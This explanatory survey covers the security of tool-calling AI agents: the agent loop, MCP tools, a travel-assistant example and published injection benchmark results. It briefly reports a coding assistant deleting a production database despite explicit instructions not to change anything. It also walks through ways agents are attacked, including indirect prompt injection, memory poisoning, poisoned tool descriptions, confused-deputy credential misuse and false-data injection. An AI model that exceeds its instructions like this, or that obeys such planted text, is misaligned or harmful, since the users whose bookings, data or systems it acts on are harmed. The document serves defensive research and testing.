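# Attack surfaces of tool-calling AI agents: reasoning, actions and messages between agents

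## How a tool-calling agent works and where an attacker can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, calls other software to carry it out, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. A chatbot returns only text, but an agent can also edit files, send mail, query a database or make a payment. Developers already offer agents that write code, browse the web and connect to outside services on a user's behalf.

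Security research on agents draws on older research into how hostile text makes language models misbehave and how faulty code lets intruders into computers. Agents combine the two problems because a stranger's text can shape a command that software executes. Many agents also hand parts of their work to other agents, which gives an attacker another place to interfere. An agent's attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can influence it, therefore includes the model's reasoning, the software that carries out its decisions, and the messages that agents send each other.

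Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It builds the model's input, runs the tool calls, stores the agent's memory and starts other agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, similarly assigns everything except the reasoning to the harness.

### The agent loop

Accounts from two developers agree on the basic cycle. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents the software behind the company's Claude Code agent, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes OpenAI's coding agent. Put simply, the steps are these:

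1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. It contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a definition of each available tool, the user's request and the conversation so far.
2. The model reads the context and plans its next step. If it has finished, it writes a message to the user and the loop ends.
3. If it has not finished, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The model itself executes nothing.
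4. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user. Anthropic's software lets developers approve some tools in advance, block others, and attach code that inspects or alters a call before it runs.
5. The harness adds the result to the context and the cycle starts again. A refusal comes back in the same way, as a result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

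A small job takes a few rounds. In Anthropic's example, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs the tests, reads two files, makes an edit and runs the tests again before reporting back. Larger jobs can take hundreds of calls, as Bolin notes, and the context grows with every result.

A tool call looks unremarkable. This one, which follows an example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), asks for a weather report:

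```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}
```

The tool returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy), which the harness adds to the context. The model can write such a call because the context already holds the tool's definition, which consists of a name, a description in plain English, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. Software can use the schema to reject a call that lacks a location, but not to check whether anyone wanted the forecast or, in another call, wanted a hotel booking canceled.

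The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Third parties write many of these servers. The harness requests a list of tools from each server, passes the definitions to the model and forwards the model's calls. Under the standard, a server must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize its outputs. The client, which is the part of the harness that communicates with the server, should prompt the user to confirm sensitive operations and display the arguments before sending them.

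Protection can differ between tools within one agent. OpenAI's Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, an environment with limits on file and network access. Tools from MCP servers run outside that sandbox, and Bolin writes that they have to enforce their own guardrails.

The most important feature of step 1 for security is that software flattens the whole context into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). Special markers show where the developer's instructions stop and a tool's output starts, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the two apart. OpenAI's interface attaches a role to each item and ranks the roles by priority, and developers train models to respect such rankings. This training makes a model more likely to ignore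 orders in low-ranking text, but the model can still follow them.

### A travel assistant

One example of a tool-calling agent is a travel assistant that reads the user's email, lists and cancels bookings through a travel company's MCP server, and keeps the user's preferences in a file between sessions. To search the web, it starts another agent whose only tool is search. The agent that divides up the task is called the orchestrator, and an agent that receives part of it is called a sub-agent. In Anthropic's software, a sub-agent starts a new conversation without the orchestrator's history and returns only its final answer, as a tool result.

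Suppose the user writes that the organisers of a conference in Oslo have emailed new dates, and asks the assistant to find flights for those dates and cancel the old hotel booking. The harness puts this request into the context along with the system prompt, the tool definitions and the saved preferences. The model calls the email tool, which returns the organisers' message. The model then writes a task for the sub-agent, giving the dates and the home airport. The sub-agent searches, opens several pages and returns a short list of flights. Next the model requests the user's bookings, finds the Oslo hotel and writes a call to cancel it. The company has set the harness to allow free cancellations without confirmation, so the call goes straight to the booking server, which cancels the room. The model reads the server's reply and writes a closing message with the flight options.

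Nothing went wrong here, but outsiders had a hand in much of what the model read:

| Text in the context | Who outside can shape it |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Nobody, unless the user pastes in someone else's text |
| Definitions of the booking tools | Whoever writes the server or breaks into it |
| Emails | Anyone who knows the address |
| The sub-agent's report | Anyone who publishes a page that the sub-agent opens |
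| Replies from the booking server | The server's operator, and hotels that can add notes to a booking |
| Saved preferences | Anyone whose text influenced an earlier session |

*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the kinds of attackers who use these entry points. A malicious content provider controls a page or document and may never use the agent. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a plug-in or package the agent depends on. Another attacker may take over an outside service that the agent accepts data from, such as a mail account.

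Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the agent, for example when a customer of the travel company tries to override the system prompt. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. Jailbreaking is related but has a different aim, because the user wants the model to produce content that its developer has prohibited. Indirect injection is the harder problem for an agent's owner, because the user has done nothing wrong and may never look at the hostile text. The travel assistant cannot avoid it by refusing to read strangers' mail, because reading mail is part of its job.

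### Three layers and a rule for assigning failures

In the reasoning layer, the model reads its context and chooses a goal, plan and next step. The action layer is everything between the model's decision and its effect: call handling, permission checks, credentials and the tool's code. Inter-agent communication covers the tasks, reports and shared records that agents pass to one another.

A failure belongs to the layer whose component went wrong, regardless of where the hostile text entered. That component is the one that did not do what it should have done with the input it received. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, similarly distinguishes attack surfaces, where an adversary can exert influence, from target components, which make up the agent's internal structure.

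Other schemes classify attacks by the route they take. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counts an injection that arrives in a tool's return as a tool-layer attack, even if the tool worked correctly. This is reasonable for deciding where to put a filter, but less helpful for finding out whether one layer can fail while the other two work. For example, the same email could carry an instruction that the model follows or a malformed attachment that crashes the program that opens it, and fixing one of these problems would not fix the other.

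The rule can be applied only if somebody has stated what each component is for. For example, the travel company decided to skip confirmation for free cancellations. MCP recommends that clients ask before sensitive operations but does not require it (the wording is "should", not "must"), so a harness that does not ask still complies with the standard. If the company's own policy required a confirmation, the same behaviour would be a fault in the action layer. If several components fail in one incident, each of them counts.

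Memory is the hardest case to assign to one layer. The Frontier Model Forum lists memory poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates what an agent stores to change its later behaviour, as a separate line of attack. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) advises developers to treat every memory store as a trust boundary. But a false entry in the preferences file can come from a fault in any layer. If a hostile email induced the model to save it, the reasoning layer failed. If the storage code let another customer write to the file, the action layer failed. If two agents share the file, and one mistakes the other's note for the user's wish because the record does not show who wrote it, inter-agent communication failed.

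Faults are harder to assign to a layer when the context is full. Anthropic's harness replaces older messages with a summary when space runs short, and according to its documentation, specific early instructions may be lost. Suppose the user said at the start to keep the hotel in Bergen, and that instruction disappeared. If a model left it out when writing the summary, the fault was in that model's reasoning. But if the harness simply cut the oldest text, the model may have chosen sensibly from what was left. Placing the harness's fault in the action layer stretches that layer's definition, which begins with the model's decision, but neither of the other layers fits better.

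The rule gives clearer answers for tool descriptions, which the server's author writes and the model reads. If a description contains an instruction and the model obeys it, the reasoning layer failed. If the description is accurate and the model picks the right tool, but the tool's code also copies the user's data to a stranger, the action layer failed. MCP doesn't require tool names to be unique across servers, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search". If the harness sends a call to the wrong one, the model didn't cause the error.

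Tool results can be classified the same way. If the email tool correctly returns an email containing instructions and the agent obeys them, that is a reasoning failure. If a booking server reports a cancellation it never made, that is an action failure. A sub-agent's report is a message between agents, even though it reaches the orchestrator in the format of a tool result and a log may not distinguish the two. But if a web page caused the sub-agent to write a false report, the sub-agent's reasoning failed before it sent the message.

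### One failure in each layer

The first example is an attack on the reasoning layer. While looking for the organisers' email, the assistant also opens one from a stranger, which contains text written as an instruction to cancel the user's hotel in Bergen. The model treats this as part of the task and writes a cancellation call. The call is well formed, the booking belongs to the user, and the harness's rules permit free cancellations. The server correctly carries out the call and cancels the room. The sub-agent's report on flights was accurate and played no part in the attack.

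An attack on the action layer needs no hostile instruction. Suppose another customer of the same travel company gives the assistant our user's booking reference and asks it to cancel. The model is right to pass the request on, because the company has made the booking server responsible for checking ownership, but the server cancels the room without checking. MCP's guidance is that a reference of this kind is a name and confers no permission, so the server should verify the caller's authority each time. The fault could also lie in the credentials. If the harness logs in with one company-wide account, every customer's request carries the same authority and the server cannot tell them apart. Wibowo and Polyzos discuss a closely related problem, the "confused deputy", in which a program misuses authority that nobody meant to delegate to it. They find the conditions for it wherever agents run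 on a user's raw credentials.

A failure confined to inter-agent communication is harder to illustrate. Suppose the user has told the assistant to cancel the Oslo hotel if the airline has dropped its Oslo route. The sub-agent finds one anonymous forum post, written by an attacker, claiming that the route has closed. It reports the claim and labels it unconfirmed, but the report format has no field for doubts, so the label is lost in transit. The orchestrator therefore receives the claim as fact and cancels the hotel, as the user asked. Both models handled their inputs properly, and the booking server cancelled the right room for the right person. If the orchestrator's instructions required it to ask for a source, however, the reasoning layer shares the blame. A report that an attacker forges and sends under the sub-agent's name would be a plainer example.

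These cases also show the limits of a prompt-level test, which sends text to a model and grades only the text it writes back. A tester can paste the stranger's email into a prompt and read the reply, but that covers only part of the reasoning failure because, as Bolin observes of coding agents, an agent's output includes the changes it makes as well as its closing message. In the ownership case, the reply would be a polite and truthful note that the booking is cancelled, and in the forum case, each model would pass if tested on its own.

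However, research has concentrated on the incoming text. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. It placed 66% of them under attacks on model input, such as prompt injection and jailbreaking, and four papers (4.7%) under tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape.

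A test can instead examine what the agent did. Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, banks, travel services and team chats in which an agent calls working tools. After each run, fixed checks inspect the state of the simulated environment, such as whether an email was sent or money moved. This distinguishes an attack that took effect from a tool call that the model hallucinated. But all of AgentDojo's attacks are text placed in content that the agent reads, so it would miss a flaw such as a booking server that never checks who owns a booking.

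## How threat models divide the agent

A threat model is a structured list of the ways an attacker could harm a system. Its author works through a description of the system, asks who could interfere with each part, and records what they could gain. This can reveal a weak point that nobody has tested, but not how often attackers use it, because the author hasn't run any attacks or counted victims.

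A list of threats compiled component by component can grow very long. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) described such systems in 86 chapters and prompted a generative model to look for threats in each component. The model produced about 1,700 candidates, which they organised into 193 threats after an expert review. The total depends on how finely they split the entries. For example, six of them concern what an interface hides from its user. They also scored 16 security frameworks against their list, and OWASP's agentic security work came first with 65.3% coverage. This score measures how far OWASP's list overlaps with theirs, but it cannot be a simple share of threats covered, because they also report that no framework covers most of any one category.

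Some threat models have firmer support than others. Dehghantanha and Homayoun graded their sources from A (peer-reviewed, with data or code that others can check) to D (industry reports). Attacks on tools and document retrieval mostly had A or B support, whereas work on defending groups of agents mostly had a C, the grade for preprints. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the 2025 edition of OWASP's yearly report on agent security listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition ties published flaws and breaches to nearly every category. The threats in those categories are now known to be real, but their frequency is still unknown. OWASP's report counts 57 security advisories for n8n, a workflow platform, and 22 for Claude Code, but the difference may reflect how hard people looked for flaws in each.

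### Three ways to divide an agent

Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow the path of data through the agent. They mark ten attack surfaces on a diagram and summarise the attacks under eight headings: prompts and content, document indexing, document retrieval, tools, cloud services, memory, multi-agent systems and the supply chain. Indexing and retrieval have their own headings because many agents search a stored collection of documents and add the passages they find to the context. An attacker can corrupt the collection or influence the search.

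They also define five classes of adversary. Three are the content provider, supply-chain attacker and hijacked outside service already described. The other two are an outsider who uses the agent with no more access than an ordinary customer, and an insider who can change its prompts, secrets or settings. Five attack paths connect entry points to harm. On one path, the attacker abuses one tool to set up the abuse of another, and each step looks harmless by itself.

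The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community led by a nonprofit foundation, and many companies use its top-ten lists as a baseline. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025) came out in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. The entries are organized by kind of failure rather than by part of the agent, so they overlap. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, then to failures that spread, and finally to people trusting the agent too much. Such an incident would involve four of the ten risks.

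The Frontier Model Forum divides the agent by the controls available at each level: the model, system controls, the harness and tools. It uses "harness" more narrowly than the term is used elsewhere, to cover planning, memory and multi-step tool use, and counts sandboxes and network limits as system controls. The Forum separates these levels because they fail differently. Models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to predict, but an engineer can put fixed limits on the execution environment and on access to tools. The same prompt injection may do little in a tightly confined agent but leak data from one with broad access to files and credentials.

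The table places each scheme on the three layers, using the rule that a failure belongs to the component that went wrong.

| Layer | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | OWASP | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Prompts and content | Goal hijack; tool misuse | Model |
| Action | Tools; cloud services | Unexpected code execution | System controls; tools |
| Inter-agent communication | Multi-agent systems | Insecure inter-agent communication | No level of its own |
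| More than one | Document indexing and retrieval; memory; supply chain | Identity and privilege abuse; supply chain; memory and context poisoning; cascading failures; rogue agents | Harness |
| None | | Exploitation of people's trust in agents | |

Tool misuse is in the reasoning row because OWASP uses the term for the misuse of legitimate tools, as the short definitions in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* show. The tool works, but the model uses it badly. Overly broad permissions can contribute, and then the problem is partly in the action layer. The last row holds attacks on the person who approves an agent's actions, who is not a layer of the agent.

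Some threat models have no separate category for communication between agents. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, splits an agent into perceiving, reasoning and acting. It puts messages from other agents under perception, collusion between agents under reasoning, and failures that spread from agent to agent under action. This makes sense for a team securing one agent, because a message from another agent is just one more input. But a team could check every agent this way and never examine the channel between them, where the sub-agent's "unconfirmed" label was lost in the forum example.

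### Identity, memory and the supply chain

Identity is hard to assign to one layer because authority moves through all three. OWASP's entry covers delegated trust, inherited credentials and chains of roles. Suppose the travel assistant's harness gives the search sub-agent the user's full login, although the sub-agent needs only web access. If the company's policy was to give each agent the least access it needs, this violates it, and the fault is in the action layer. If the sub-agent's login is limited but the orchestrator accepts a forged report in the sub-agent's name, the fault is in the communication layer. The Frontier Model Forum lists identity management as an open problem.

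A false memory entry can come from a fault in any layer, as described earlier. Chu addresses this by making memory one of seven layers, arguing that stored text can cause harm in a later session, long after the source page or email has gone. That is a good reason to audit memory separately, but it doesn't show which component let the false entry in.

"Supply chain" describes when and how the attacker got in, not what failed. Tampering with a model's weights corrupts its reasoning, while tampering with a package corrupts the code that carries out its calls. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool threatens both, because it can run hostile code and return hostile text to the model. An investigator would have to find out which of these did the damage.

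### Harm spread over steps, components and time

Chu argues that attacks on agents are emergent, compositional and temporally extended, and that these properties have no counterpart in a model that only answers questions.

An attack is emergent if the harm comes from a combination of permitted actions. Chu defines "semantic privilege escalation" as a sequence of tool calls that are each authorised but together do more than anyone meant to authorise. For example, the travel assistant is allowed to read the user's email and open web pages. If it includes a private detail from an email in its request for an attacker's page, it leaks that detail through two permitted actions. A permission check applied to each call separately would allow both.

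Chu uses "compositional" to mean that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack routed through another. In Chu's example, a customer-service agent passes a case to a billing agent, along with a summary from its memory that an attacker has corrupted. Authentication succeeds because the message does come from the customer-service agent. Someone testing either agent alone would see ordinary support tickets or refunds.

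The same scenario shows how an attack can extend over time. A customer attaches a receipt containing an instruction in tiny text to approve certain future refunds without checking them. The agent saves the instruction to memory and handles the ticket normally. Six weeks later, in another session, it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Neither session's log contains the whole attack. Chu sorts attacks by this delay: within a single model call, within a session, across sessions, or over a period not bounded by sessions. The last class includes triggers hidden in a model's weights and gradual drift that has no single cause.

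These are reasoned examples, and Chu's survey doesn't establish how common such attacks are. They aren't wholly new either. Chu compares the delayed refund to a known database attack that also lies dormant. The survey counts research papers, and one person made all 144 of its classifications. Nine of these are for attacks on coordination, the wider software ecosystem and governance that unfold across sessions or have no session limit. Chu calls such attacks the most severe threats, but one of the three examples given, corruption of long-term memory, belongs to the memory layer, which is outside this group.

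### One flaw or several

Some security specialists think that most of these categories describe a single flaw, the mixing of instructions and data in the model's context. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is the clearest official statement of this view. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. The NCSC argues that a model offers no such separation because inside it there is only ever a "next token", as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The agency therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

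The view explains a lot. Help Net Security reports that OWASP connects prompt injection to six of its ten risks, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun found that their sources agree it is the main way attackers get in. The view extends to groups of agents, because an orchestrator reads a sub-agent's report in the same stream as its other input. *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (The Next Web, 2026) also argues that a set of July cases share one flaw, although it locates the failures in what surrounds the model.

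Chu similarly concludes that every attack in the survey's tool layer works because tool output enters the context without being marked as coming from the least trusted source. This conclusion follows partly from the classification, which assigns injections to the tool layer when they arrive in tool output. But the layer also includes studies of agents that break into other people's software, and unmarked tool output does not seem to explain those.

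The argument for several surfaces starts with harms that would remain even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly. A booking server that never checks ownership would still cancel the wrong person's room. Help Net Security describes an MCP package that shipped fifteen clean versions before its publisher added one line of code to steal data, and that line would run regardless of what the model understood. It also describes a coding assistant that deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. That failure came from the model's reasoning, with no attacker and no instruction disguised as data.

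False data is also a problem for the one-flaw view. Suppose an attacker emails the travel assistant a wrong date for the conference. The message contains no instruction, so a model that treats it purely as data will still book the wrong flight. FPT IS's *Agent Data Injection*, a page from an IT services company, describes research by Choi and colleagues (2026) on attacks through data that agents already trust. Defences that stopped nearly all of the older, instruction-based attacks let these through about half the time. Someone who holds the one-flaw view could reply that the flaw is a failure to track who wrote what. That definition covers the false date, but it also covers the booking server, and repairing the server is a different job from retraining a model.

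Nguyen and colleagues similarly distinguish a flaw in a tool from a flaw in how an agent chooses to use tools. An attacker who controls the agent's choices can get the effect of running code on a machine without finding a bug in the software. The two flaws need separate fixes, because correcting the software would not prevent this attack and a more discerning model would still leave any software bugs in place.

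Chu offers a proof that defences do not transfer between layers. Suppose a defence *d* reads only the data of layer *i*, and an attack *a* places its payload only in the data of layer *j*. If the two kinds of data have nothing in common, *d* receives the same input with or without the attack. Therefore:

Pr(*d* detects or blocks *a*) = Pr(baseline)

Here the baseline is the chance of detection without *d*. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the data never overlap. In practice, effects cross layers. An email that hijacks the model produces a cancellation call, and a rule requiring confirmation can stop that call without using the email as input. Chu also says that the memory and tool surfaces in the refund scenario are not independent.

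The one-flaw view plausibly explains the start of many attacks, but the booking server case is enough to show that it is incomplete. Its supporters could still be right that most real harm involves a confused model, but threat models cannot show how often that happens.

### What would show that one layer failed alone

Chu treats two surfaces as distinct if an attack on one is undetectable at the other without extra instruments, and if they need different defences. Independent failure is a stricter condition because it requires one layer to cause harm while the other two meet their specifications. Two surfaces could pass Chu's test even if every harm needed faults in both. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a joint fault in which a coding assistant reads a hostile instruction in a project's documentation and runs the program it names. They blame both the trust in retrieved text and the lack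 of any check on execution.

The travel assistant suggests what evidence to look for:

- **Reasoning:** A tester confirms that the booking server and permission rules work as specified, uses no other agents, and places a stranger's instruction in an email. The model then requests a cancellation that the user never wanted, and does not request it when the instruction is absent.
- **Action:** The tester replaces the model with a fixed script that makes exactly the call a correct model would make. If the server still cancels another customer's room, the model's reasoning cannot be the cause.
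- **Communication:** Each agent acts correctly when it receives accurate and complete input. The tester then forges or alters only the message between them, and the harm appears.

If repairing a layer stops the harm, that is weaker evidence that the layer caused it. In the reasoning test, a confirmation step would prevent the unwanted cancellation even though the permission rules had worked as specified. This would show that the action layer can keep a reasoning failure from causing harm, but not that the action layer caused the failure.

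Where the fault lies also depends on the specification. Microsoft warns that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, because its boundaries were unclear or its permissions too broad. All three layers may then comply with the specification, and the fault is in the design. Dehghantanha and Homayoun tell operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. If the travel company adopts that assumption, its permission rules have to limit what a hijacked model can do, so the cancellation prompted by the stranger's email is a failure of the action layer. If the company instead requires the model to ignore instructions from strangers, the same cancellation is a reasoning failure.

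## Attack experiments on the agent's reasoning

Researchers test an agent's reasoning by planting hostile text in something the agent will read and checking whether it then does anything the user didn't ask for. Results vary widely, even for one model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that attackers got Claude Opus 5 to follow a planted instruction in 0.18% of attempts when it was operating a computer through its screen, and in 90.93% when it was writing code and faced a stronger attacker. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, therefore means little without details of the task, the attacker and the number of attempts.

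### How hostile text changes a plan

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, write the agent's decision as a function of two inputs:

y = F(q, C)

Here q is the user's request, C is the material that outsiders supply, such as tool descriptions and results, and y is the resulting tool call. An attacker who runs a tool server or a web page can change part of C but not q or the model. The user's request stays in the context, so both it and the attacker's text can influence the model. The attack succeeds if the model treats the attacker's text as guidance for y. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a harmless text file, and the injected text makes it open the user's private login key instead. The agent still uses a file-reading tool, as the user wanted, so checking only which tool it chose would not reveal the attack.

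That attack changes an argument, but injected text can also change the choice of tool or the whole goal. It could make the travel assistant forward an email that it only needed to read, or lead it to treat moving the trip to another company as the user's real goal. A changed argument is probably the hardest to notice, because the rest of the call is what the user asked for. A changed goal can do more damage, because every later step works toward it and may look sensible given the step before.

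Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this mixing of commands and data "instruction boundary collapse". Gao and colleagues looked for signs of it inside models by measuring attention, which is how a model weighs the earlier parts of its context as it writes. In a successful attack, attention peaked over the user's request, the description of the chosen tool and the injected instruction. A detector they trained on such patterns caught 93.4% of unauthorised behaviour and raised false alarms in 6.7% of legitimate cases. These results fit the idea that two instructions compete for one decision, although Gao and colleagues caution that attention is noisy and doesn't directly show what influenced the model.

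A model can also notice that something is odd and go along with it anyway. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving a five-question algebra quiz to two assistants, Claude and Codex, and asking for complete worked answers. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from a PDF. Both assistants recognised that the document was odd but still solved the extra problem. The test was too small to show how often this happens, and it caused no harm. The hidden problem could work without looking hostile because it resembled the rest of the assignment and the request for complete answers arguably covered it.

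### Commands and false facts

Most injection attacks give the model a command. Others supply only a false fact, such as the wrong conference date in the earlier example, and a filter that searches for instructions cannot catch them. Nothing in the wording of "the conference starts on 14 May" shows whether the date is correct. To catch the error, the agent would have to compare the date with another source or know that the sender is not authorized to announce it.

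Some attacks fall between hidden instructions and false evidence. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes malicious scripts containing comments meant to reassure any AI model that screened the code. Cloudflare classes these comments as hidden instructions, but a comment that vouches for a script is also false evidence, and it could mislead a model that obeys no instructions in the script. To measure the effect, Cloudflare's researchers inserted varying amounts of such text into scripts they already knew to be harmful, so a model that called one of them safe was wrong, whatever reason it gave.

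Choi and colleagues found that defenses against commands do not reliably protect against false facts, so false facts deserve separate tests. Most attack success rates that developers publish count only instructions that the model followed.

It is also less clear when acting on a false fact counts as a reasoning failure. If an attacker breaks into the conference organisers' real mail account and sends the wrong date, a model that books flights for that date has handled its input properly. The model would be at fault if it disregarded reasons to doubt the date, such as an unfamiliar sender or a different date on the conference website.

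### Memory and tool descriptions

As with the delayed refund, hostile text can arrive long before the task it is meant to change. In the MINJA attack, which Chu cites, an attacker with no direct access to an agent's memory plants false entries in it through ordinary queries. The entries got into memory 98.2% of the time. An entry can cause harm only if the agent later retrieves it during a relevant task and the model acts on it. Other work in Chu's survey found that planted entries could redirect an agent across tasks.

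A test that starts every run with an empty memory will miss attacks that poison the agent's memory in one session and take effect in a later one. Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, found no benchmark that measures these attacks across sessions. As a result, we can't compare a standard success rate for poisoned memory with the rates for hostile emails and web pages.

Tool descriptions are another slow route of attack. Because the model reads every description before it begins work, a poisoned one can influence it even if it never calls that tool. For example, text in the description of a currency converter could change how the model uses the email tool. Chu describes a malicious MCP server that looks like any other provider to the agent but leaks data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions. Reviewing the descriptions at installation helps only until the server's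 operator changes them. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit both tool descriptions and results, and they tested their detector on a separate set of attacks for each.

### Rates in the newest tests

Developers report injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, but the level of detail varies widely. VentureBeat compared four companies' documents around June 2026. Anthropic covered four kinds of task and showed how attacks succeeded more often over repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of task, Meta used AgentDojo, and Google published no injection results.

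The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the most informative of the recent ones, includes a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. In one contest, contestants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Gray Swan reported that they succeeded against every model. For the benchmark, the firm selected 1,804 attacks that worked across several models. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money.

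For the coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan also built. Gray Swan trained the coding version against earlier Claude models on the same scenarios used in the test, then ran it unchanged against the new models. For the browser test, professional attackers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused those attacks on newer models. Software checked whether each injection had worked.

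| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Up to 15 | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same scenarios, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
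| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, none |

The safeguards are probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

When a filter flags a request as possibly concerning cyberattacks, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, that model served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or on the 2,826 that it answered in the test with the stronger attacker. The coding figures of 9.26% and 56.87% therefore describe the product that customers use, but reveal little about the new model's own reasoning. The lack of successful attacks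 on Fable 5.1 doesn't establish that its reasoning is robust either, because the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks before they reached it.

The system card for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.

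OpenAI reports separate results for direct attacks, which are typed into the chat, and indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The two smaller models in the family failed on slightly fewer indirect attacks, 3.32% and 2.94%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection in OpenAI's October results, equivalent to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%.

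The gap suggests that a test confined to the chat window would badly understate an agent's exposure, though by how much is uncertain because the attacks also differed. The direct attacks on GPT-5.6 came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose injections OpenAI had used to train the model. A low failure rate against a familiar attacker is weaker evidence than the same rate against a new one. Results can also vary between kinds of tool, so a good score on one kind can hide failures on another. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that in OpenAI's June tests GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness on connectors, which link the model to outside services, but 0.910 on function calls.

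The available attack success rates for Google's models come from outside tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust non-Anthropic model, with attackers succeeding 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts. Most other non-Anthropic models fell between 24% and 53%. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but a model that resists attacks during short tasks could plausibly fail to resist them during longer ones.

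These numbers can't be used to rank the companies because the tests differ in task, attacker, safeguards and number of attempts, and any of these could explain a gap between two models. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, from a study of 14 models, that combines adaptive attacks with isolated variables, meaning that the tester changes one factor at a time. To compare two models, the tester would keep the task, tools and attack budget the same and replace only the model. To learn whether emails are more dangerous than web pages, the tester would keep the same model and try the same attack in each.

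### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Early benchmarks compared agents by running the same attacks against each one. AgentDojo, released in 2024, became a common choice, and Meta's injection results in mid-2026 still came from its 97 tasks. Shared attacks make results easy to reproduce, but a good score may only show that the model can resist the attacks on a fixed list. Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security and cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), in which stronger adaptive attacks, revised in response to the defence, got past defences against jailbreaks and injections. Old AgentDojo scores are therefore best read as a record of how models handled the attacks of their time.

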